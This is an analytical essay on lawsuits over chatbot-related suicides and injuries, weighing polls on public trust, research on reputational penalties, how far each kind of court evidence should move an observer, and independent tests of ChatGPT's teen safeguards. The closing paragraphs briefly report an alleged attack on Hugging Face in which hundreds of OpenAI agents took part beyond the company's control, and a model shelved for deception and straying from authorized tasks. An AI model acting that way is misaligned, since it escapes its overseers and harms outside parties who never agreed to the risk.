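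Their later study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), gives opponents of liability their best evidence. In the late 1980s, patients began suing over defective jaw implants. The manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending itself. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patenting of these implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical devices. Congress responded in 1998 by protecting suppliers of implant materials from most of these suits.

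DuPont could leave the tiny market for jaw implants at almost no cost, but ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product. A developer that rents its model to other companies is in a position closer to DuPont's. A startup that builds a therapy app on the model might pay the developer a few thousand dollars a year while exposing it to multimillion-dollar suits, especially if courts adopt the component theory that Garcia used against Google. The developer might then ban all therapy apps, including good ones.

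These studies suggest that the effect of liability on innovation depends on its size and on who bears it, though none of them covers software and patent counts are a rough measure of useful invention. For OpenAI, fifty awards of $10 million each look like the moderate liability that Viscusi and Moore associate with more research, but the same awards would probably put a small company out of business.

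Congress has sometimes replaced lawsuits when it feared losing a product. After suits over a childhood vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the American market in the 1980s, Congress created a fund that compensates injured children without proof of fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund, at 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. A yearly charge of 75 cents for each of ChatGPT's 900 million users would raise $675 million, enough to cover the first row of the table. But the vaccine fund relies on an official list of injuries and how soon after a dose each must appear, and nobody has the evidence to write such a list for chatbot conversations.

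## Whether the suits change how far users trust chatbots

Publicity from the suits could cost OpenAI more than the awards if it drove away enough users. It is hard to tell whether this is happening, because trust in AI, trust in a company and use of its product don't always change together, and one can rise while another falls. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) uses data from the polling firm Morning Consult to rank 198 kinds of product by how much Americans distrust the brands they know. AI comes tenth, and prescription medicines, which millions of people take every day, come eighth.

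### Views of AI in general

Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, before Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. It was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people. The question could miss an effect of the lawsuits, though, because people who were already more concerned than excited have no stronger answer to choose.

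Other surveys did find a change. The share of Americans who told Morning Consult that they do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025, the month the Raines sued, to 36% in May 2026. Semafor reports that in a Gallup and Bentley University survey that month, nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

The timing is consistent with an effect from the suits, but also with many other causes. In Morning Consult's May survey of 1,048 adults, 31% agreed that people were developing unhealthy relationships with AI products, the complaint closest to those in the suits. Larger shares agreed that AI spreads misinformation (39%) and that it threatens jobs (38%).

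Wording also affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that used random samples. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026 found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the figures vary so much with the question that only repeated surveys by the same pollster can show a trend.

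Some poll questions hardly measure trust in chatbots. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Someone can hold that view and still rely on ChatGPT for advice about a rash.

### Views of particular companies

Surveys about companies allow a better test, because only some AI companies are defendants. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand to do the right thing and subtracts the share who don't from the share who do. The average "net trust" for ten AI brands fell from 12.1 points in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with bad headlines about layoffs, deepfakes and privacy as well as mental health.

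In the year to April 2026, the main defendants in the injury suits lost no more trust than the other companies, which suggests that the suits did not cause much of the decline. OpenAI lost 2.2 points and Character.AI lost 2.5. Google's Gemini gained 6, although Google had been a defendant in Garcia's case since 2024. The six of the ten brands whose companies are not among the main defendants (Anthropic, Apple, DeepSeek, Meta, Perplexity and xAI) lost an average of 2.5 points.

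The comparison is rough, because each brand had its own news that year and two-point changes could be sampling error. Many people also had no opinion to change, since in March and April 2026, 44% of adults had no view of OpenAI and 64% had no view of Character.AI.

Politics affects these ratings too. Democrats' net trust in the ten brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. Axios (2026) found a similar split in its annual reputation poll, where OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The suits are unlikely to explain much of the partisan gap, because a teenager's death is not an obviously partisan matter.

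People may also separate a product from its maker, so headlines that name OpenAI may do little to change how they feel about ChatGPT. In spring 2026, Morning Consult found that ChatGPT had a net trust of 18 among Americans, while OpenAI had only about 9. In July, after many more suits, YouGov still found that people who knew ChatGPT liked it better than the average AI brand, with scores of 22.4 and 10.4.

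Polls about the suits mostly measure opinion on who should pay. DOAR (2026), a trial-consulting firm, surveyed 1,010 people eligible for jury service and reported in March that two-thirds supported holding companies liable for suicides related to chatbots. The day after the Raines sued, Tellwut asked visitors to a survey website a similar question in *Family of teenager who died by suicide alleges ChatGPT is to blame* (2025), and 53% said AI companies should bear responsibility. That result is weak evidence because anyone could join and the question described the tools as "misused".

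People can want a company to pay for harm and still trust its product. A driver might think a carmaker should compensate people hurt by a faulty airbag, for example, but buy the same make again. The suits could also increase trust if they led to better safeguards. In Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, safety guardrails were the top answer, at 44%, to a question about what would make people trust AI more.

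### Experiments on news of AI failures

An experiment can isolate the effect of one kind of news by showing it to only some people, which a poll can't do. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on forecasts by either a person or an algorithm. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

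*Algorithmic Transference*, a 2023 paper by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people on how far distrust spreads. Participants read about a mistake by an algorithm or an official in a government service, then judged how likely another algorithm or official was to fail. They generalized more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another, because they thought of algorithms as much alike. If people think of chatbots this way, a suit against OpenAI would also reduce trust in Claude and Gemini, and comparing companies would miss most of the effect. That could explain why OpenAI lost no more trust than companies that had not been sued over a death, but not why trust in Gemini rose.

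*Chatbots and Mental Health* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, describes the closest experiment to the subject of these suits. The researchers showed people companion chatbots' replies to users in a mental-health crisis. People reacted badly to the unhelpful and risky replies, which the researchers saw as a danger to the companies' reputations. But people who dislike a reply they are shown in an experiment may not give up an app they use every day.

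None of these experiments tested news of a lawsuit, which also includes the company's denial. Researchers could test this directly by showing half the participants a summary of the Raines' claims and OpenAI's answer, then tracking everyone's ChatGPT use for several months. About a third of American adults say they trust OpenAI. Researchers would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a three-percentage-point fall in that share. They would also need people who had not already heard about the case.

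### Parents and schools

Parents might react most strongly, since many of the best-known suits concern teenagers. *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (Powell, 2026) reports a survey in which 76% of parents were less than comfortable with such chatbots for children. *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reports that 56% of parents with school-age children want schools to block students' use of AI completely, and about another quarter want less of it.

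The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, reports nearly the opposite. Its *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) draws on two polls of 3,055 parents in total and states flatly that parents don't want bans. But its main evidence is that only 1% want no screen time for learning and 11% want screens banned in the earliest grades. A parent could favor laptops in class and still want chatbots blocked on them, which is roughly the situation in Emma's suit against Google. On the more relevant question of whether AI helps or hurts, parents split 46% to 41%.

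*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports survey data from Common Sense Media showing that nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot, as have nearly three-quarters by age 13. Most of the young users say they turn to chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

There appears to be no record of a wave of cancellations over the suits, or of a school ban that cites them. Parents rarely announce why they delete an app, so some restrictions would go unrecorded. The clearest restriction was Character.AI's own ban on open-ended chat for minors. Those users stopped because the company shut them out, so their stopping doesn't show whether they still trusted it.

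Some of the public reaction has come through state legislatures instead. Lawmakers introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Parents who can't easily keep their children away from chatbots may prefer to ask for safer ones.

### ChatGPT's weekly users

The number of people using ChatGPT has kept growing. The figures in this table come from OpenAI, and the last two may cover more of its products than the earlier ones.

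| Date | Weekly users | Suits around that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 700 million | The Raines sue on August 26 |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Seven more suits follow on November 6 |
| February 2026 | 900 million | A California judge coordinates twelve cases |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | Florida sued on June 1 |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | More than 50 suits by September 4 |

AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that the July figure covers all of OpenAI's products, including its programming tool Codex. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the September figure as a "collective" total.

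Changes in ChatGPT's growth are not good evidence of how the suits affected trust. Growth slowed after the first suits, from about 50 million users a month between August and October 2025 to about 20 million a month from then until July 2026. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion users by the end of 2025, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, but AFP links the delay to competition. Growth sped up again in August and September, when there were far more suits.

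Steady growth wouldn't show that the suits had no effect either, because nobody knows how fast ChatGPT would have grown without them. Suppose they drove away 3% of the 700 million people who used it in August 2025, or 21 million people. The total would still have risen by 500 million by September 2026, and no statistic would show that it would have risen by 521 million without the suits.

Many of the new users may also live in countries where few people have heard of the cases. ChatGPT's net trust in April 2026 was 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India. Over the previous year, it rose in most of the countries where Morning Consult measured the change, but fell in the United States, Canada and Australia. Canadians had a particular reason to lose trust after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in February, but net trust there fell 3 points, less than half as much as in Australia.

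American figures are therefore more useful. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 42% in August and 38% in November. The last survey began the day after the seven suits were filed on November 6, so it could capture a reaction to the Raines' case but hardly any reaction to those seven. The share fell more slowly after August, but the November survey included about 1,090 people, so the slowdown could easily be chance.

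User counts also don't show changes in what people use a chatbot for. Someone who stops telling ChatGPT about their depression but still asks it for recipes remains a weekly user. OpenAI could check whether fewer people confided in ChatGPT after August 26, 2025, but the comparison would be hard to interpret. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which some users found colder.

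People may also keep using a chatbot because they think the danger applies to others. When Morning Consult asked Americans whom they trust to use AI responsibly, they gave themselves a net score of +16 and AI companies −14. Someone who trusts themselves to use AI responsibly can read about Adam Raine, blame OpenAI, and see no reason to change their habits.

### What research on corporate reputation predicts

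Economists have a way to estimate what a scandal costs a company beyond its legal bills. They measure how far its share price falls when the news breaks, compared with the rest of the market, and then calculate

reputational loss = fall in market value − expected legal costs.

If a company worth $100 billion loses 3% of its market value on the news and expects to pay $400 million in fines, damages and lawyers' fees, its reputational loss is the remaining $2.6 billion. That is investors' estimate of what lost business and worse terms will cost it.

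*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993), by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, applied this method to more than 100 cases of alleged corporate fraud. Legal penalties explained less than a tenth of the fall in the companies' value, so most of the loss was reputational. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), by Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly, found that companies that broke environmental laws also lost value, but only about as much as their legal penalties cost them.

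The proposed explanation is that the people who punish a company are the ones who do business with it. Customers who have been cheated, or fear they will be, can leave or demand a lower price. The neighbors of a polluting factory may never have bought anything from it, so they have no business to withdraw. British evidence in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), by John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo, supports this. Among firms that financial regulators had penalized, the reputational loss was many times the fine when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, but the share price did not fall when it hurt outsiders.

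If this holds for chatbots, suits by users and their families will damage a developer's reputation more than suits over harm to outsiders, such as the killing of Suzanne Adams or the Tumbler Ridge victims. The state suits over false claims of safety should do the most damage, since they accuse OpenAI of deceiving its own customers. The law would have to provide nearly all the deterrence against harm to outsiders.

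The prediction is uncertain because a programmer who pays for ChatGPT may feel no closer to a suicidal teenager than a factory's customers feel to its neighbors. The penalty might then come mostly from people who see themselves or their children in the plaintiffs, such as parents and people who use chatbots for company or medical advice. Most users also pay nothing, so OpenAI loses less money when one of them leaves than when a business cancels its contract, and an employer buying software for its accountants has little reason to care about Character.AI's role play.

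Suits by outsiders can also make users worry about their privacy. If OpenAI responds to the Tumbler Ridge shooting by reporting more people to the police, some users will trust it less with their secrets, even though they were never at risk from the shooter. Judge Corley's order to release the shooter's conversations may have a similar effect on people who had assumed nobody else would read theirs.

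Nobody can yet test the prediction with OpenAI's share price, because its shares don't trade publicly. Alphabet's do, but the company is worth so much that normal daily changes in its share price would hide the effect of a suit over Gemini. Subscription cancellations would be a better measure, particularly if OpenAI compared parents' cancellations with other users' in the weeks after a widely reported case.

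## What a lawsuit shows about a company's trustworthiness

Someone deciding whether to rely on OpenAI or Character.AI wants to know whether the company is competent, honest and careful with its users. Courts don't rule on that question, but lawsuits produce evidence about it, and the complaint is the first and weakest piece of that evidence.

### How far each kind of evidence should move an observer

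Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief, multiplies the odds that a company is careless by how much likelier the new evidence would be if it were careless than if it were careful. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. An observer starts with a 30% belief that a large chatbot company is careless. Careless companies of its size face a suit with probability 0.95, and careful ones with probability 0.85. After a suit, the belief becomes

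(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.880 ≈ 32%.

A lawsuit hardly changes the observer's belief that the company is careless, because a careful company of that size would probably have been sued too. If the observer instead sees an internal document that is eight times as likely to come from a careless company as from a careful one, the odds that the company is careless rise from 3:7 (30%) to 24:7 (about 77%).

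The table extends the example to other kinds of evidence. Its ratios are also assumptions, and each row starts again from 30%.

| Evidence | Times likelier from a careless company | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 1.12 | 32% |
| Ruling that the case may proceed | 1.2 | 34% |
| Settlement without admission | 1.4 | 38% |
| Verdict under strict liability | 2 | 46% |
| Verdict of negligence | 5 | 68% |
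| Revealing internal document | 8 | 77% |
| Verdict with punitive damages | 12 | 84% |

A complaint is the weakest evidence about a company because anyone can file one. It may still quote strong evidence, such as a chatbot message that the company admits is genuine, which deserves weight on its own. A ruling that a case may proceed adds little, since the judge has assumed that the plaintiff's allegations are true. A settlement is slightly stronger evidence because companies settle more readily when they expect to lose, though they also settle to avoid legal bills and publicity.

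Some verdicts are better evidence about a company's trustworthiness than others. A strict liability verdict is more about the product than the company's care. A negligence verdict means that people who heard both sides found the company careless, but they only had to think this more likely than not. Punitive damages are the strongest evidence because the plaintiff must meet a stricter standard of proof and trace the misconduct to the company's leaders.

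A good internal document can be stronger evidence of a company's trustworthiness than a negligence verdict, because employees wrote it before they had a lawsuit to defend and readers can judge it for themselves. Sworn testimony is usually weaker evidence than such a document. For example, in a suit over a 2010 death in a General Motors car, an engineer testified that he had not approved a change to the ignition switch. A document showing his signed approval surfaced in 2014.

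Documents can also mislead, because lawyers search through huge numbers of messages and show the public the worst. The ratio of eight would fit a search that turns up something damning at 80% of careless companies and 10% of careful ones. If a more thorough search turned up something damning at 95% of careless companies and 50% of careful ones, the ratio would be 1.9 and the belief would rise only to 45%.

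An alarming memo can also reflect well on the people who wrote it. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’* that evidence unsealed in the news publishers' copyright suit shows OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warned that AI products could replace journalism. A company is no safer if its staff never write such warnings. What managers did after reading them is better evidence of trustworthiness, which is why the messages about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account matter so much.

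Multiplying the rows together would count some evidence more than once, because the rows overlap. A jury may base its verdict on the same document that newspapers have already printed. Counting lawsuits can cause the same problem. Bernard and Hendrix list 13 complaints against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026, but the eight from state attorneys general overlap so heavily that together they deserve little more weight than one. Treating those eight as independent would raise the belief from 30% to 51%.

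### Company size and the choice of cases for trial

If suits arrive at random, a careless company with a 0.95 probability of being sued at least once expects 3 suits, and a careful one with a probability of 0.85 expects 1.9. With ten times as many users, they would expect 30 and 19. Each would then almost certainly be sued at least once, so the first suit would not help tell them apart. The total would still help, but only someone who knew how many suits a careful company of that size attracts could interpret it. No chatbot company provides that benchmark.

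Size also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose one company has 900 million users and seriously injures one in 10 million of them each year, while another has 20 million users and injures one in a million. If half of the injured people sue, the larger company faces 45 suits and the smaller one 10, although the smaller company's product is ten times as dangerous to each user. Lawyers also prefer defendants who can pay. Since October 12, 2026, the bankruptcy stay has blocked most new suits against Character.AI, so the number of suits it faces no longer indicates how safe it is.

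A different distortion affects the cases that reach a jury. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that these cases are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes. In their model, two sides go to trial only if

*P*ₚ − *P*d > (*C* − *S*) / *J*,

where *P*ₚ and *P*d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, *C* is the combined cost of a trial, *S* is the combined cost of settling and *J* is the award. If a trial costs $2 million, settling costs $500,000 and the award would be $10 million, the plaintiff must be more than 15 percentage points more optimistic than the company. When a transcript is so damning that both sides put the plaintiff's chance near 90%, they settle. Trials therefore come mostly from the doubtful cases.

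Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials regardless of the legal standard. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee find only modest support for that prediction but plenty for the basic point that cases that go to trial differ from those that settle. In what they consider perhaps the best test, David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review medical malpractice files. Claims that involved a real error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims that didn't.

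The bias does not always run in that direction. In thirteenth-century private prosecutions, 82% of defendants in contested cases were guilty, compared with 37% in cases the parties had tried to settle. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) found that average settlements in New York were very close to average judgments, which suggests that there may sometimes be little bias.

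The ChatGPT cases will probably resemble the malpractice claims. OpenAI has more at stake in a verdict than any one family, because dozens of other plaintiffs would use that verdict, and OpenAI knows its own records better than the families do. It therefore has reason to settle the cases it expects to lose and go to trial in the ones it expects to win. If so, several early victories for OpenAI would be weak evidence that it had been careful.

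Judges choose bellwether cases partly to limit this bias, but defendants can still settle before trial. K.G.M., the plaintiff in the first Los Angeles social-media trial, sued Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok. Snap and TikTok both settled confidentially, Snap a week before jury selection and TikTok within hours of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). The jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube therefore does not show that Snap and TikTok were more careful.

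### What a confidential settlement hides

The amounts of the settlements that Character.AI and Google reached in January 2026 are not public. A payment of $50,000 would suggest that they wanted to avoid lawyers' fees, while $20 million would suggest that they feared losing. Even a published amount can leave unclear how likely a company thought it was to lose, because a 50% chance of paying $10 million and a 5% chance of paying $100 million both have an expected loss of $5 million.

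The loss of documents is more serious. Companies usually hand over records on condition that the other side keeps them private and returns or destroys them when the case ends, so the next family to sue has to start again. General Motors settled the ignition-switch case confidentially in 2013, and other owners kept driving the affected cars for about five months before the company began recalling them.

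Families often have good reasons to accept a confidential settlement. It protects a dead child's private messages, brings money sooner and spares the parents a trial. But secrecy can hide a danger from other users, so some states limit it. Florida law voids any part of an agreement that conceals a "public hazard", which can include a product, though no court appears to have applied that rule to a chatbot.

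State lawsuits can reveal some of what private settlements keep hidden. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports that Kentucky's newly unredacted complaint includes a March 2025 email in which a user told Character.AI's help center about a chatbot's abusive replies. If the email is genuine, the company had a specific warning seven months before it announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors. How its staff responded would be better evidence of how careful the company was than the email alone.

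### What the companies changed after the suits

Both companies have changed their products repeatedly since the suits began.

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual chats with minors | Megan Garcia sues the same day |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls and starts routing some sensitive chats to more deliberate models | The Raines sue on August 26 |
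| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chat for minors | Three families sue in September |
| January 20, 2026 | OpenAI announces the rollout of age prediction | Seven plaintiffs sue on November 6 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A judge coordinates twelve cases |
| August 18, 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sues on June 1 |

Announcing safety features is weak evidence that a company cares about safety, because a careless company would announce them too. Independent tests are better evidence. In November 2025 the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, tried OpenAI's parental controls on a simulated teenager's account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* reports delayed enforcement, exposure to risky content and weak age checks.

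The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on October 7, 2026, is the largest public test so far. It used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from the industry it evaluates, including companies whose products it tests.

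*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, which is an improvement if the Raines' account of GPT-4o is right. But ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. Parental alerts also failed on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked about self-harm for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Other conversations lasted up to an hour. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

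OpenAI told Fried that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. That could explain the result, since the older accounts would have had time to link. The testers could check this by repeating the conversations a day after linking the accounts. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account because of something that happened that evening needs to know that the alerts may not work until the next morning.

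OpenAI's other answers are less convincing. It said ChatGPT was showing crisis hotlines to minors more often, but that increase doesn't measure how often it failed to show one when it should have. The testers also registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13, and the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI replied that its software relies on several signals and can take two weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised that users who "state their age is between 13 and 17" would be moved automatically. The company may have meant an age entered in a form, but parents could easily think it included one given in conversation.

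Age prediction also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults placed in the teen version had to supply an official ID or a selfie video to get out. A company that wants to identify more children has to accept more of these errors.

The other changes have had less outside testing. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, by its own measure, but no independent test appears to have isolated the effect of routing those conversations to different models. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of Character.AI's ban either. Child-safety advocates welcomed the ban when the company announced it, but questions arose about how the company would check ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It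 Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Oberoi could not reproduce the alleged behavior in October 2026, but one reporter's attempt is weak evidence. The law firm CMS reports that smaller developers responded to the ban by setting up services to attract the displaced teenagers, and that such services are generally far less safe.

### Whether the companies learned or gave way

The dates of the companies' changes are weak evidence that they acted only when sued, because families have filed suits so often since late 2025 that almost any change would closely follow one. Announcements made on the same day as a suit are ambiguous too. Engineers can't build a new safeguard in a day, so the company must have started work earlier, but it may have seen the suit coming or chosen that day to publicize work it had already done.

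Some evidence supports the view that OpenAI learned. In February 2026, *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which address the weakness OpenAI had admitted when the Raines sued. In May, OpenAI announced training to recognize danger that builds up gradually, according to *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose* (Ticong, 2026). No court had ordered either change, but OpenAI announced the second after Sam Nelson's parents sued over this same kind of danger.

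The withdrawal of GPT-4o doesn't fit well with the idea that OpenAI learned from the lawsuits. When OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. It stayed available for more than five months after the Raines sued. When OpenAI retired it, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That commercial reason doesn't show whether OpenAI had come to regard the model as unsafe.

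Character.AI's ban was more costly, since it removed about a tenth of the company's declared US accounts while the company was losing money. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, called the ban a "bold step forward" that he hoped would raise the bar for others, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) instead links it to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits. Both explanations could be true, because employees who already wanted a safeguard may not persuade the company until a lawsuit makes refusing expensive.

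On balance, pressure explains the record better, especially for GPT-4o. A working alert helps a teenager whatever the company's motive, but the motive affects whether the safeguard lasts. A company that acts only under pressure may drop a safeguard once the suits end, and a buyer of Character.AI could reverse the ban for the same reason. A costly safeguard would be better evidence of trustworthiness if the company introduced it before anyone was hurt or kept it after scrutiny ended.

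### Conduct in court

EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms* reports that OpenAI defended itself by citing Adam Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT and the company's parental-consent rule. This defense is poor evidence of OpenAI's character, even though it struck many people as callous, because a defendant in California risks losing such a defense by leaving it out of its answer to the complaint. Lawyers for a careful company would probably have raised it too.

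A company has more freedom in what it demands from the other side. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, and for photographs and videos. Above the Law (2025) ridiculed the request, which the family's lawyers called "intentional harassment". OpenAI had a legal reason to ask, because people who knew Adam could testify about his state of mind and his relationship with his parents, which bear on causation and damages. The company has said that it seeks only information relevant to the case. But it could have asked the family to name his close friends and relatives, which would have identified most of the useful witnesses without a list of mourners.

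A month later, OpenAI itself objected to a broad request, after a judge ordered it to give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million user conversations. In a letter that Willison (2025) quotes, the company complained that plaintiffs could make such demands "without first narrowing for relevance". The two positions are legally compatible, because the Raines had made their son's life the subject of a lawsuit, while most of the 20 million conversations belonged to people uninvolved in the publishers' case. Still, OpenAI could have narrowed its own request for the guest list first, as it wanted the publishers to do with theirs.

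The publishers have since made the more serious accusation that OpenAI deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them. They asked the judge to punish the company for both, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI had argued earlier in the case that keeping chats its users had deleted would break its privacy promises. A judge's finding that OpenAI hid evidence would reveal far more about its honesty than any defense in *Raine*, and would make the absence of damaging documents in other cases less reassuring.

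OpenAI's treatment of critics has drawn a similar complaint. During its litigation with Elon Musk, it sent subpoenas to groups that supported a California AI safety bill, including Encode and The Midas Project. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the recipients saw this as intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to preserve evidence for the Musk case. The groups say it demanded their private messages about the bill, which that reason would justify less well than questions about funding from Musk.

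### Evidence from outside the courts

Lawsuits can force a company to produce records under oath, but the records come years late and often concern a product that no longer exists. Published safety tests are more current, but the company chooses what to test. GPT-4o, for example, had a perfect score on single self-harm prompts, but OpenAI later published a much lower score for longer conversations.

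An incident report can be good evidence of a company's honesty and bad evidence about its competence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Admitting that counts in favor of OpenAI's honesty and against its monitoring. Observers who only count incidents would penalize the companies that report the most and reward those that look less hard or keep quiet.

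Outside audits avoid some of these problems if the auditor can see internal data and publish the results without permission, but many auditors depend on the company for access or fees. The Youth AI Safety Institute could not see OpenAI's internal data, so it could not check the company's figures on hotlines. It did set its pass mark at 95% and repeat the same prompts after the launch, which makes its findings easier to check than a company's assurance. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Bonifacic (2026) consulted child-safety experts who wanted OpenAI to prove that it could be trusted before they approved such a product.

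A decision that costs a company money can be stronger evidence of its trustworthiness than any of its statements. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a careful company would shelve such a model 60% of the time and a careless one 20%, someone who had put the chance that OpenAI is careless at 30% would lower it to about 13%.

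Those numbers may be too generous. OpenAI was already under investigation over the Hugging Face attack, so even a careless company might have held the model back. The reported faults, deception and straying from authorized tasks, have little to do with how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had come out that month. If OpenAI published both models' results on the same tests, outsiders could see whether it had fixed the faults or relaxed its standard for release.
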